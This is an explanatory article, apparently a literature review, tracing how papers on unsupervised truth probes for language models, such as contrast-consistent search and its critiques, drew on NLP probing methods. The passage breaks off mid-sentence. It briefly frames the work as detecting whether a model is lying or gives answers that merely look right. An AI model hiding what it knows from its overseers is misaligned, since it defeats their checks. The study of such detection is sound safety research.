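# How papers on latent knowledge in language models cited the NLP probing literature, 2022–2025

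## What NLP researchers had learned about probes by 2022

Probing is a way of finding out what a neural network represents internally. A researcher records the numbers a trained network computes while it processes some input, then trains a small separate classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of the input from those numbers. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies software for human language, took up the method around 2016 to study what their networks had learned about grammar. By the autumn of 2021 they had also published a good deal on how its results can mislead. From late 2022, a new set of papers, many of them motivated by AI safety, used the same kind of classifier to find out what a language model "knows" to be true, or whether it is lying. Readers need to know what the earlier work had established to judge how far these papers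 took account of it.

### Activations and probes

A language model processes text in layers. The first layer turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each later layer computes a new vector for the word, using information from the words around it. These vectors are called activations, hidden states or representations. In ELMo, a 2018 language model studied in several of the probing papers below, a word's vector at each layer has 1,024 numbers. Nobody can tell by looking at these numbers whether they encode that "run" is a noun in "a long run" and a verb in "they run".

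A probe tests whether a property of a text can be predicted from a model's activations. The researcher collects sentences in which people have labeled the property, such as each word's part of speech, runs the model over them and stores the activations from one layer. The researcher then trains a classifier, the probe, on part of this data to predict the labels from the activations, without changing the model. The probe's score is its accuracy on the rest of the data. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, put this in general form. A model f maps an input x to an output and produces activations at each layer, and a probe g maps the activations at a chosen layer to a predicted property z. The score therefore depends on the probe and the probe's data set as well as on the model and its training data. Most problems with probing come from treating the score as a fact about the model alone.

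The simplest probes are linear, which means that they make predictions from a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with one or more hidden layers, can pick up more complicated patterns. The basic arrangement had hardly changed by 2025, when *LPASS*, a paper on detecting software vulnerabilities, described linear probes placed after each layer of a large language model to predict simple characteristics, such as the number of lines in a piece of code.

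### Diagnostic classifiers

Belinkov traces the idea to two papers of 2015, by Arne Köhn and by Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers on fixed word vectors. In 2016 several groups moved on to the inner layers of networks, more or less at once. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, worked on networks that classify images. Their probe at each layer computes

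softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the layer's activation vector, W and b are the probe's own weights, and softmax turns the result into a probability for each class. They trained the probes to predict the class of the image, blocked any feedback from probe to network, and compared the probes to thermometers that take the temperature at many points at once. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the probe's error on held-out images fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last layer they probed, with one tiny reversal on the way.

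Two observations in that paper are relevant to the later disputes. Alain and Bengio pointed out that a layer cannot add information about the input, because it only transforms the output of the layer below, but that a linear classifier can extract the information more easily from deeper layers. They also probed a small, untrained network for handwritten digits, and the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% through its randomly weighted layers. So a probe can do better on a network's activations than on its raw input even when the network has learned nothing.

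Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process*, used probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to test hypotheses about how a network solves a problem. They trained small recurrent networks, which read their input one symbol at a time, to work out bracketed sums such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)). Two obvious strategies work from left to right. A recursive strategy solves each bracket separately and stores the unfinished outer results, so after reading the 3 it should hold −1, the value of the innermost bracket. A cumulative strategy keeps one running total, which should be 6 at that point. Hupkes and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict each strategy's sequence of intermediate values from the network's activations. Across 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the predictions had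 a correlation of 0.95 with the cumulative values and 0.52 with the recursive ones.

The experiment is good because it tests two specific hypotheses on the same activations and the gap between them is wide. Hupkes and colleagues also reported that the probes did well on left-branching expressions and badly on right-branching ones, which the cumulative account does not predict. But they concluded that high probe accuracy indicates that the network computes the information, and that low accuracy indicates that the information is absent. That general principle is stronger than the experiment supports. They did warn that more complex probes might infer features "that are not actually used by the network". Most of what NLP researchers learned about probes over the next four years expands on that warning.

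### Control tasks

A probe can predict parts of speech accurately even if the model doesn't represent them, because most words nearly always have the same tag. If the activations identify only which word is present, the probe can still learn that "table" is a noun and "of" a preposition. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure how much of this memorising a given probe can do.

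They worked with the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text in which every word has one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For each distinct word in the vocabulary (a word type) they drew one tag at random, with the same odds as the tags have in the real data. Every occurrence of the word then received that tag, whatever the sentence around it. If the draw made "dog" an adverb, then "dog" was an adverb everywhere. The result is a control task. It has the same inputs and the same possible answers as the real task, but no model could have learned the labels from language, since they did not exist before the draw. A probe can succeed only by memorising the list. Hewitt and Liang trained the same kind of probe on both tasks and took the difference:

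selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Their results for the first contextual layer of ELMo, in percent, show why the difference matters. The upper three rows use the usual settings, with 1,000 units in each hidden layer of the MLPs. For the lower three, Hewitt and Liang limited the probes to 10 dimensions. Small mismatches in the last column come from rounding.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
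|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer, 10 dimensions | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| MLP, two hidden layers, 10 dimensions | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

The probes were about equally accurate on the real part-of-speech tags. But the ordinary one-layer MLP also got 92.8% of randomly assigned tags right, so its 97.3% on the real tags is weak evidence that the model represents parts of speech. The linear probe did better on this test, though it still got 71.2% of the random tags right. Dropout, the most popular remedy at the time, switches off random parts of a probe during training. It did not help: at one common setting, the one-layer MLP's selectivity (its accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random ones) fell from 4.5 to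 4.1. Shrinking the hidden layer increased selectivity and lowered accuracy on the real tags by a tenth of a point.

Selectivity could also cast doubt on comparisons between layers. In part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first contextual layer and 96.6% on the second. Earlier papers had taken differences like this to mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But selectivity was lower on the first layer, at 26.0 against 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggested that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer and that the probe relies on it. Instead of a thermometer, they proposed thinking of a probe as a craftsperson, whose work depends on skill as well as materials.

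Belinkov noted that control tasks suit properties of single words, because they measure how much a probe memorises word types. It is less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence, and truth is a property of whole statements. For sentence-level properties he pointed to a different check, which he had developed with Abhilasha Ravichander and Eduard Hovy. They trained a model on data in which the property never varied, so that the model had no reason to learn it, and found that a probe could often detect the property anyway.

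### Information-theoretic probing

Some NLP researchers thought that selectivity punished the wrong thing. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that memorising is part of knowing a language, word learning being the plainest case, and that a criterion which favours bad memorisers will favour bad probes. They proposed to say exactly what a probe is supposed to measure. If T is the property (the tag) and R the activation vector, then the amount R reveals about T is their mutual information:

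I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty, in bits, about a word's tag before seeing the activations, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For English, H(T) was 3.61 bits, and 0.23 bits remained after a probe used the activations of BERT, a widely studied language model of the time.

Researchers estimate the remaining uncertainty, H(T | R), from a probe's cross-entropy, which is its average loss on held-out data. In expectation, this estimate is never below the true value, so a worse probe makes the activations look less informative than they are. On this definition, researchers should therefore use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex, which is the reverse of the usual advice.

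To put a number like 3.38 bits in perspective, Pimentel and colleagues replaced control tasks with control functions. A control function c deliberately throws away part of the activation vector's content. Theirs threw away context, by swapping BERT's vector for a fixed vector that is the same wherever the word occurs. The gain is what BERT offers beyond that:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

The comparison covered eleven languages, with fixed vectors from an older system called fastText as the baseline. BERT gave more information than fastText about parts of speech in only five languages, and the gain in each was less than 9% of the total uncertainty. For the grammatical relations between words, where context should matter more, BERT gave more information in every language, but the gain was at most 12%. A few of the part-of-speech gains were negative, which is impossible in theory and shows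 how rough the estimates are. Even so, the results weaken the case for treating high probing accuracy as a discovery about BERT, since most of the information was available from the word alone.

According to Belinkov's summary, Pimentel and colleagues' gain criterion and the control task turned out to be almost equivalent, in theory and in experiments. Pimentel and colleagues had shown that their practical estimate of the gain is off by the difference between two fitting errors, one for the probe on the full activations and one for the probe on the reduced ones. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) restated that result alongside a similar analysis of control tasks, and noted that the error in the estimate is small when the two probes fit about equally well.

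Pimentel and colleagues also proved that a model's activations contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does. The proof rests on the mild assumption that no two sentences produce the same activations, which means the activations determine the sentence. A perfect probe would therefore give the same result for every such model, and that result would describe the language rather than the model. They conceded that researchers really want to know how easy the information is to extract, but they offered no measure of this.

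Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had one. They imagined two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the activations for a set of words, only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both already share a good probe p, the cost of the labels is

−Σ log₂ p(label | activation)

summed over all the words. A confident and correct probe makes this small. But Bob does not have the probe, so Alice must pay for conveying it too, and a complicated rule costs more than a simple one. The total is the description length. Accuracy counts only how well the probe ends up doing; description length also counts what it took to get there.

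Voita and Titov computed it in two ways. The variational code charges for the probe's weights directly. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a distribution α over possible weights, training produces another distribution β, and the charge is the divergence between them, KL(β‖α), on top of the expected cost of the labels. The online code never sends the weights. Alice sends a first small block of labels with no model at all, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both sides train a probe on that block, Alice uses it to encode the next, larger block, both retrain on everything so far, and so on to the end of the data:

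L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block | probe trained on all earlier blocks)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block. If the activations have a clear structure with respect to the property, the probe catches on after a few examples and the later blocks are cheap. This version needs nothing beyond ordinary probe training, repeated on growing portions of the data.

Voita and Titov tested description length on Hewitt and Liang's control task, using an MLP with two hidden layers on ELMo's lowest layer, which has no context and so makes word identity easy to read. Accuracy was 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, so accuracy alone would suggest that ELMo represented the random tags better. The variational code was shorter for the real tags, as it should be, at 163 kilobits against 267. One layer up, the lengths were 85 and 470 kilobits. Across ten probe settings at the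 lowest layer, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Description length therefore did not need the hand-tuning of probes that selectivity had required.

Pimentel and colleagues recommended using the strongest available probe, while Voita and Titov recommended a measure that penalizes stronger probes. They disagreed less than it appears, because Pimentel and colleagues were asking how much information the activations contain, and Voita and Titov were asking how easily it can be extracted. Ease of extraction seems more useful for claims about what a model represents, given the proof that the amount of information is already fixed by the input.

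### Amnesic probing

These refinements all concern how a probe's score relates to the activations. They don't establish whether the model uses the information the probe finds. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) addressed this question by removing the information. If a model relies on parts of speech to predict words, then deleting part-of-speech information from its activations should make its predictions worse.

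The deletion uses iterative nullspace projection, an algorithm that Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) devised in *Null It Out* to remove information such as gender from word vectors.

1. Train a linear probe, with weights W, to predict the property from the activations.
2. Find the nullspace of W, the set of all vectors x for which Wx = 0. Along these directions the probe detects nothing.
3. Project every activation vector onto that nullspace. This erases the components the probe relied on and moves each vector as little as possible.
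4. Train a new linear probe on the projected vectors. It will usually find other directions that still carry some of the property, so project again.
5. Stop when no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label.

A linear classifier distinguished a set of male-associated words from female-associated ones with 100% accuracy before the procedure and 49.3% after 35 rounds. A small nonlinear network still reached 85.0% afterward. Ravfogel and colleagues expected this, since their guarantee covers only linear classifiers.

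Elazar and colleagues applied the procedure to BERT's final layer and measured how often the model then predicted the correct word. They needed a control of their own, because any deletion may do damage. So they also removed an equal number of directions chosen at random. The results for three of their six properties, in percent:

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction before | After removal | After removing random directions |
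|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.34 | 94.12 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Grammatical relations | 76.00 | 94.12 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 94.00 | 94.21 | 93.75 |

There is strong evidence that BERT uses coarse parts of speech to predict words. Removing them lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while the random deletion lowered it by fewer than five. Accuracy recovered fully when the researchers gave the correct tags back to the model and retrained its output layer. By contrast, a probe found the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing that information did not hurt word prediction, so BERT was not using it at that point to predict words.

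The method struggles with grammatical relations. Removing them lowered accuracy from 94 to 7, but the procedure had to remove 738 directions to erase them, and removing 738 random ones did nearly as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also reported that across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the effect of removal (p = 0.871). Six points are too few to establish much about a correlation either way, and the phrase-boundary result is stronger evidence by itself. But when the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about a point, and the middle layers seemed to depend on them more than the last layer did. The finding that BERT does not use phrase boundaries is therefore limited to the layer and task tested.

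A probe can also find information that the model uses. Belinkov cites a 2018 study by Mario Giulianelli and colleagues, who used a probe's gradients to shift a language model's activations towards the correct grammatical number and found that the model's own grammar improved. Together, these experiments show that high probe accuracy doesn't establish whether the model uses the information, and that the way to find out is to intervene on the activations.

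Elazar and colleagues acknowledged that their method removes only what a linear classifier can find and may also remove correlated properties. They called for nonlinear replacements. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reported that one well-chosen projection hides an attribute from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of projection do, and changes the rest of the representation space less. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaced the linear probe with a neural network and used its gradients to decide what to erase.

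### Belinkov's review

A newcomer could learn all this from one short article that Yonatan Belinkov wrote for a computational linguistics journal. It sets out the basic method in one notation, then reviews its shortcomings: what to compare a score with, how complex the probe should be, whether correlation supports a causal claim, how well a data set represents a task, and the fact that a probe finds only properties someone thought to look for. It also covers control tasks, control functions, description length and amnesic probing. The journal accepted the article on 8 September 2021, though later papers often date it 2022. The first latent-knowledge paper, which introduced contrast-consistent search, came out in December 2022, more than a year later.

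The review ends with modest advice. Belinkov recommends that researchers set upper and lower bounds for the probe's score and use a proper control, which means a control task for word-level properties and a control data set for sentence-level ones. Researchers who care how easily a property can be extracted may also want to measure the probe's complexity, and those who care whether the model uses the property may want to intervene. Belinkov explicitly did not expect every study to do all of this. It is fair to judge later work the same way. A paper that claims only that truth is linearly readable from some layer needs less evidence than one that claims to have found what the model believes.

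### Named, discussed or applied

A reference list doesn't show how a paper used the works it cites, so it helps to distinguish three levels of acknowledgement. A paper names an earlier work if the work appears in its references, discusses it if the text describes what the work found or proposed, and applies it if an experiment uses the work's method. Among the probing papers, for example, Pimentel and colleagues only name Alain and Bengio, in a string of citations for the view that probes should be simple. Elazar and colleagues discuss selectivity and explain in an appendix why it does not fit as a control for amnesic probing. Voita and Titov apply control tasks and build on Hewitt and Liang's code. A paper that cites only Belinkov's review names the review but none of the papers it covers, although readers can find them all through the review.

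A paper's references can also depend on the version, because papers in this field usually appear first as preprints, and their authors can add references when they revise them. Alain and Bengio posted their paper in October 2016, but a later version cites research from 2017 and refers to the original as their previous work. The amnesic probing paper appeared as a preprint in 2020 and as a journal article in 2021. Each entry in a citation record therefore covers only one version of a paper, and a reference missing from the first preprint may appear in the published version.

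The same later version of Alain and Bengio's paper cites none of the NLP probing papers, and Hupkes and colleagues do not cite Alain and Bengio. Nobody treats either omission as misconduct, and Hewitt and Liang describe the idea of probing as having arisen independently in the two fields.

By 2022, researchers studying the internals of language models were also divided into two communities. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe how a community around "mechanistic interpretability", the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network, grew up in computer vision and among AI safety researchers, then moved to language models without engaging the NLP researchers already studying them. Popular guides for newcomers to that community often begin their reading on language models with papers from 2021 or 2022, so someone who entered the field that way could easily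 have never encountered a control task. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that newer probing methods "inherit many critiques" from the classic literature.

Authors may omit a citation because they don't know the earlier work, and in some cases that is a likely explanation. But they may also know a method and judge that it does not fit their problem, as Elazar and colleagues did with selectivity, or they may run an equivalent check under another name. The reference list looks the same in every case, so distinguishing these reasons requires the text of the paper, its later versions, and any explanation its authors gave when asked.

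## Contrast-consistent search and its critics

NLP researchers trained their probes on labeled data. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to find out what a language model knows when people can't supply the labels, because a question is too hard for them or because training has rewarded the model for answers that merely look right. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), therefore trains a probe for truth without labels. It relies on the fact that either a statement or its negation is true, but not both.

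### How CCS works

CCS starts from a set of yes-no questions and ends with a linear probe.

1. The researcher writes out each question twice, once with each answer. "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a contrast pair. For a movie review, the two endings might be "positive" and "negative". One text in each pair is correct, and the researcher doesn't need to know which.
2. The language model processes both texts. The researcher keeps the activation vector at the end of each one, usually from the last layer.
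3. The two vectors in a pair differ in an obvious way that has nothing to do with truth, since one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, the researcher takes all the "Yes" vectors, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, then does the same for the "No" vectors. CCS does not work at all without subtracting the means.
4. A linear probe turns each normalised vector h into a probability that the text is true, p = σ(θ·h + b), where θ and b are the probe's weights and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

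Training adjusts θ and b to make the sum of two penalties as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs. With x⁺ for the "Yes" text and x⁻ for the "No" text, they are

consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would allow a useless probe that gives 0.5 to every text, which the confidence loss prevents. If a probe gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to the "No" version, its consistency loss is (0.9 − (1 − 0.2))² = 0.01 and its confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04. A probe that gives 0.5 to both has a consistency loss of 0 but a confidence loss of 0.25. Burns and colleagues trained the probe ten times from random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss.

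To answer a question, the probe averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). In the example this gives 0.85, which counts as "Yes".

CCS sorts questions into two groups but doesn't determine which group has the answer "Yes", because a probe that gives high probabilities to false statements can be just as consistent and confident as one that gives them to true statements. Burns and colleagues described a way to settle this without labels. If two statements land in opposite groups, the claim that both are true must be false, so the group where that combined claim lands is the "No" group. In their experiments, however, they scored each test set both ways and reported the higher accuracy. This used the correct answers to make one binary choice per test set, and it meant that no score could fall below 50%.

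### Accuracy with and without labels

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten data sets, which covered sentiment, topics, reading comprehension, story endings and common sense. They compared CCS with zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model the question and taking the answer it rates as more probable. Because models often favour one answer word over another, they also calibrated the zero-shot answers by shifting the threshold until half of the predictions fell on each side. As an upper limit they trained a logistic regression, an ordinary linear classifier, on the same activations with the correct labels. Accuracy in percent, averaged over data sets and prompts:

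| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Mean without T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 90.5 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 71.2 |
| Top principal component | 64.6 | 76.5 | 59.9 | 66.7 | 78.3 | 58.9 | 69.2 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.0 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 90.7 | 83.7 |

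The mean excludes T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten data sets. The third row shows results for a simpler method without labels, which became important to the critics. It subtracts one normalised vector in each pair from the other, finds the direction along which these differences vary most, and splits the questions into two groups at zero along that direction.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for calibrated zero-shot. T5 improved by 12.7 points, but the other four models gained less than 2 points on average, and RoBERTa got slightly worse. CCS was also less sensitive to prompt wording, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points, against 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot. Supervised logistic regression reached 83.7%, so the activations held much linearly readable information about the right answers that CCS did not recover.

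All these scores measure agreement with the datasets' labels. For a movie review, the "truth" is whether the reviewer liked the movie. Nobody has an independent record of what the model represents as true, so the scores cannot show directly that CCS recovers it.

### The paper's own checks

Burns and colleagues wrote that, in practice, CCS "just finds a direction in representation space that attains high accuracy". Because accuracy alone didn't show what that direction was, they ran several checks on what it might be.

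Burns et al. trained CCS on each data set and tested it on every other one, including data sets with different answer words. A probe trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same data. This test is a partial control, because a probe that had learned a quirk of the Amazon reviews should fail on questions about physics or story endings, but it would not expose a quirk common to all the data sets. Because the scoring picks the better of the two labellings for each test set, a direction that meant "true" in one data set and "false" in another would also pass.

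Burns and colleagues also tried to separate what the model knows from what it outputs. They put a series of absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, hoping the model would imitate them. UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The result is encouraging, but UnifiedQA was the only one of the six models that the prefix substantially hurt. Burns and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unusual text rather than from imitation. CCS was also less robust with activations from UnifiedQA's decoder, the half of the network that writes the answer, where its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

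A further test on DeBERTa is better evidence that CCS does more than copy the model's output. Burns and colleagues put the answer word in the middle of the prompt, so the model's prediction at the end of the text should have little to do with the question. CCS still classified Amazon reviews with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for a method that used the model's outputs at the same position.

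Belinkov's review had recommended an upper and a lower bound for any probe's score. Burns and colleagues' logistic regression is a proper upper bound, but their paper has no lower bound of the same kind, such as a probe with random weights or a probe on an untrained model. Zero-shot accuracy isn't such a bound, because it measures the model's answers and not how well an arbitrary probe would do on the activations. Burns and colleagues also didn't remove the direction they found to see whether the model's answers changed, as a test like amnesic probing would have required.

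### The reference list

Burns and colleagues call the output of CCS a "lightweight probe", but the March 2024 version of their paper cites none of the earlier work on diagnostic classifiers, control tasks, information-theoretic probing or amnesic probing, nor Belinkov's review. The related-work section covers zero-shot prompting and truthfulness, including the proposal by Paul Christiano and colleagues that named the problem of "eliciting latent knowledge". The paper's logistic regression is a diagnostic classifier, the basic method of the probing literature, though the paper does not call it one.

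The closest predecessor that Burns and colleagues mention, in an appendix, is a 2016 paper by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues. It showed that the differences between word vectors for pairs such as "she" and "he" reveal a gender direction. Burns and colleagues described their principal-component method as similar in spirit, except that it needs no labels. The 2016 paper also prompted later NLP work on removing gender from word vectors, including the nullspace projection behind amnesic probing. Neither the appendix nor the main text cites that later work.

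The paper gives no reason for the omission. Unfamiliarity with NLP is an unlikely one, because Dan Klein, one of the four authors, is a prominent NLP researcher, and the reference list includes two NLP papers that he co-wrote. The omission may instead reflect the paper's aims. Burns and colleagues presented CCS as a way to get correct answers out of a model, so they compared it with other ways to get answers. Control tasks also don't transfer to CCS in any obvious way, because Hewitt and Liang's test replaces real training labels with random ones and CCS has no training labels. That would explain why they didn't run a control task, but not why they didn't cite Belinkov's review, whose questions about baselines and causal use apply to any probe.

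### Random probes and simpler methods

Early criticism came from within the AI safety community, on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers in the field discuss their work. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) supplied the missing lower bound on accuracy by testing untrained linear probes with random weights. These probes averaged about 75% accuracy on some of the easier data sets, and CCS did better, though not by a huge margin.

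The way CCS prepares its data helps explain the high baseline. The two texts in a pair are identical except for the answer, and normalisation removes most of the effect of the answer word. On an easy data set, much of the remaining difference may concern which answer is right, so even an arbitrary direction will often pick up some of it. The scoring rule then reverses the predictions of any probe that is wrong more often than right. The contrast pairs and the scoring therefore account for some of CCS's accuracy.

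Roger also asked whether the direction CCS finds is the only one. This mattered because Burns had argued in a companion forum post that a future model would represent only a few "truth-like" features, among them what it actually believes, so researchers could list the candidates and pick out the right one with a little extra information. Roger found a direction with CCS, searched again among directions at right angles to it, and repeated the process. For most data sets, he found more than 20 such directions with accuracies similar to the first.

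This procedure closely resembles iterative nullspace projection, which Roger's post points readers to. Ravfogel and colleagues had needed many rounds to hide gender from linear classifiers, so someone who knew their work would have expected truth to be readable along many directions too. The finding counts against a single truth direction, but it doesn't show that the model has 20 different notions of truth. One reader of the post pointed out that if every coordinate of a vector is the same signal plus a little noise, the coordinate directions are at right angles to one another and each reveals the signal almost perfectly, even though there is only one signal.

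In another forum post, in May 2023, Scott Emmons questioned the loss function. Emmons cited the original paper's results, in which CCS averaged 71.2%, the principal-component method 69.2%, and a second simple method, which looks for a direction that splits the differences into two clusters, 69.8%. The two simpler methods are 97% to 98% as accurate as CCS, although neither has a loss function based on logical consistency. Emmons concluded that the performance comes mainly from the contrast pairs and that the consistency loss adds little. Burns and colleagues had viewed the same results favorably, as a sign that truth is prominent enough for several methods to find.

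Emmons's percentage somewhat overstates how close the simpler methods come to CCS, because guessing already gives 50%. If we count only accuracy above 50%, the simpler methods achieve about 91% and 93% of what CCS does. T0 is also an exception, with an accuracy of 58.9% for the principal component and 77.6% for CCS. The CCS loss function seems to help sometimes, but the similar averages make it hard to argue that CCS succeeds because it exploits a special property of truth.

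### Arbitrary features can satisfy the loss

Burns and colleagues motivated CCS by saying that few other features in a model are likely to be as consistent as truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the loss function itself does not single out truth.

Take any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, for instance whether the question has an even number of letters. Now define a probe by p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The two losses are

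consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

confidence loss = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

The second term is zero because either h or 1 − h is always 0. The probe has the best possible score, and the rule h determines its answer to every question.

Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second result. For any probe and any target rule, there is another probe that gives the rule's answers and has exactly the same loss, provided the confidence term is symmetrical. The new probe keeps the original outputs wherever the original answer matches the rule, and elsewhere replaces both p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) with 1 minus their value. This reverses the sign of the consistency error but doesn't change its square. The original confidence loss would change, because it rewards outputs near 0 and ignores outputs near 1. Farquhar and colleagues regarded that as a flaw and used a symmetrical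 version, min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻)}², which stays the same.

The proofs are short and allow the probe to be any function of the text, but CCS uses a linear function of the activations. A linear probe may be unable to express, for example, whether a question has an even number of letters. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that their theorems show only that the probes described in the proofs exist, not that training finds them. The theorems still remove the theoretical argument for CCS. If CCS finds truth, the reason must lie in the model, the prompts or the training procedure, and nobody had an argument that these would favour truth.

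The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann had raised a similar objection a few months earlier in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Farquhar and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that CCS sometimes learned features uncorrelated with truth, and arguing that consistency alone can't guarantee that a method has identified truth. "Most people believe this" is nearly as consistent as "this is true", because people who believe a statement usually reject its negation. Common opinion is a more worrying alternative to truth than the number of letters, since a language model is very likely to represent it.

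### Planted distractors

To find out what CCS learns in practice, Farquhar and colleagues added a second feature to the text and checked which feature the probe picked up. They used three of the original data sets and three models: T5, a version of T5 trained further to follow instructions, and Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They compared CCS with the principal-component method, a standard clustering algorithm, random probes and supervised logistic regression, using 50 random seeds for each.

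In the simplest experiment, half of the movie-review prompts ended with the word "Banana" and the other half with "Shed", assigned at random. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods had classified the original reviews well, but adding the word reduced their accuracy to 50%, the level of guessing. The principal-component and clustering methods separated the prompts by the added word instead. The CCS probes fell into two groups depending on their random starting weights, and a substantial number of them identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

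A more realistic version replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and after each review added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again at random. The probes mostly predicted Alice's view rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues cautioned that the probe may track Alice's opinion, or may only detect whether the word in her opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt.

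In an experiment on topic classification, the opinion was less explicit. The examples in the prompt showed an anti-capitalist character, Alice, answering correctly except when a text was about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla learned to give her wrong answers about companies but classified other topics well. Wording also affected accuracy on a set of questions about common misconceptions. Accuracy rose when the prompt included instructions to interpret each question literally, although a method that reads the model's own knowledge should not depend on such instructions.

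The results varied more than the main examples suggest. The instruction-trained T5 was less affected by the random words, and its probes followed Alice's opinion only when the prompt repeated it. It also kept high accuracy in the company experiment. On topic classification with Chinchilla, the random words "banana" and "shed" had little effect on the principal-component and clustering methods. Farquhar and colleagues reported every random seed, whereas Burns and colleagues kept the best of ten by loss, so the experiments do not show how often the original procedure would have chosen the planted feature. Even so, one clear failure of this kind shows that a low loss and a confident probe do not guarantee truth.

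Supervised logistic regression worked well in all the experiments, so the information about the reviews was still in the activations and could be found with labels. This supports the broader conclusion that methods without labels find whatever feature is most prominent. It is less encouraging for CCS, which was designed for questions that nobody has labels for.

In a forum post about the paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues said they were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to directly help make AI systems safe, and 70% confident that the same was true of consistency-based methods in general. They had been keen to use CCS when it appeared.

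Farquhar and colleagues cite only Alain and Bengio from the earlier probing work, as the reference for the word "probes". As a precedent for their main finding, they cite a 2019 result from a different field, by Francesco Locatello and colleagues, which shows that a model can't reliably separate the underlying factors in its data without supervision or built-in assumptions. That comparison is apt, arguably more so than control tasks. Their bibliography does include some recent NLP work on the concepts and beliefs inside language models.

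### Cluster normalisation

If a planted word misleads the probe, one remedy is to remove the word's effect before training. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to do this without knowing what the distracting feature is. They also explained why a word like "banana" has any effect, even though it appears in both texts of a contrast pair and should cancel out when contrast-consistent search compares them.

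Their explanation is that a model also represents combinations of features. If "positive" followed by "Banana" has its own direction, and "positive" followed by "Shed" another, then the gap between the two texts of a pair is slightly different in the two groups. Call these gaps Δ₁ and Δ₂. Ordinary normalisation subtracts the average over the whole data set. Leaving aside how truth itself combines with the planted word, the difference between the two vectors in a pair is then

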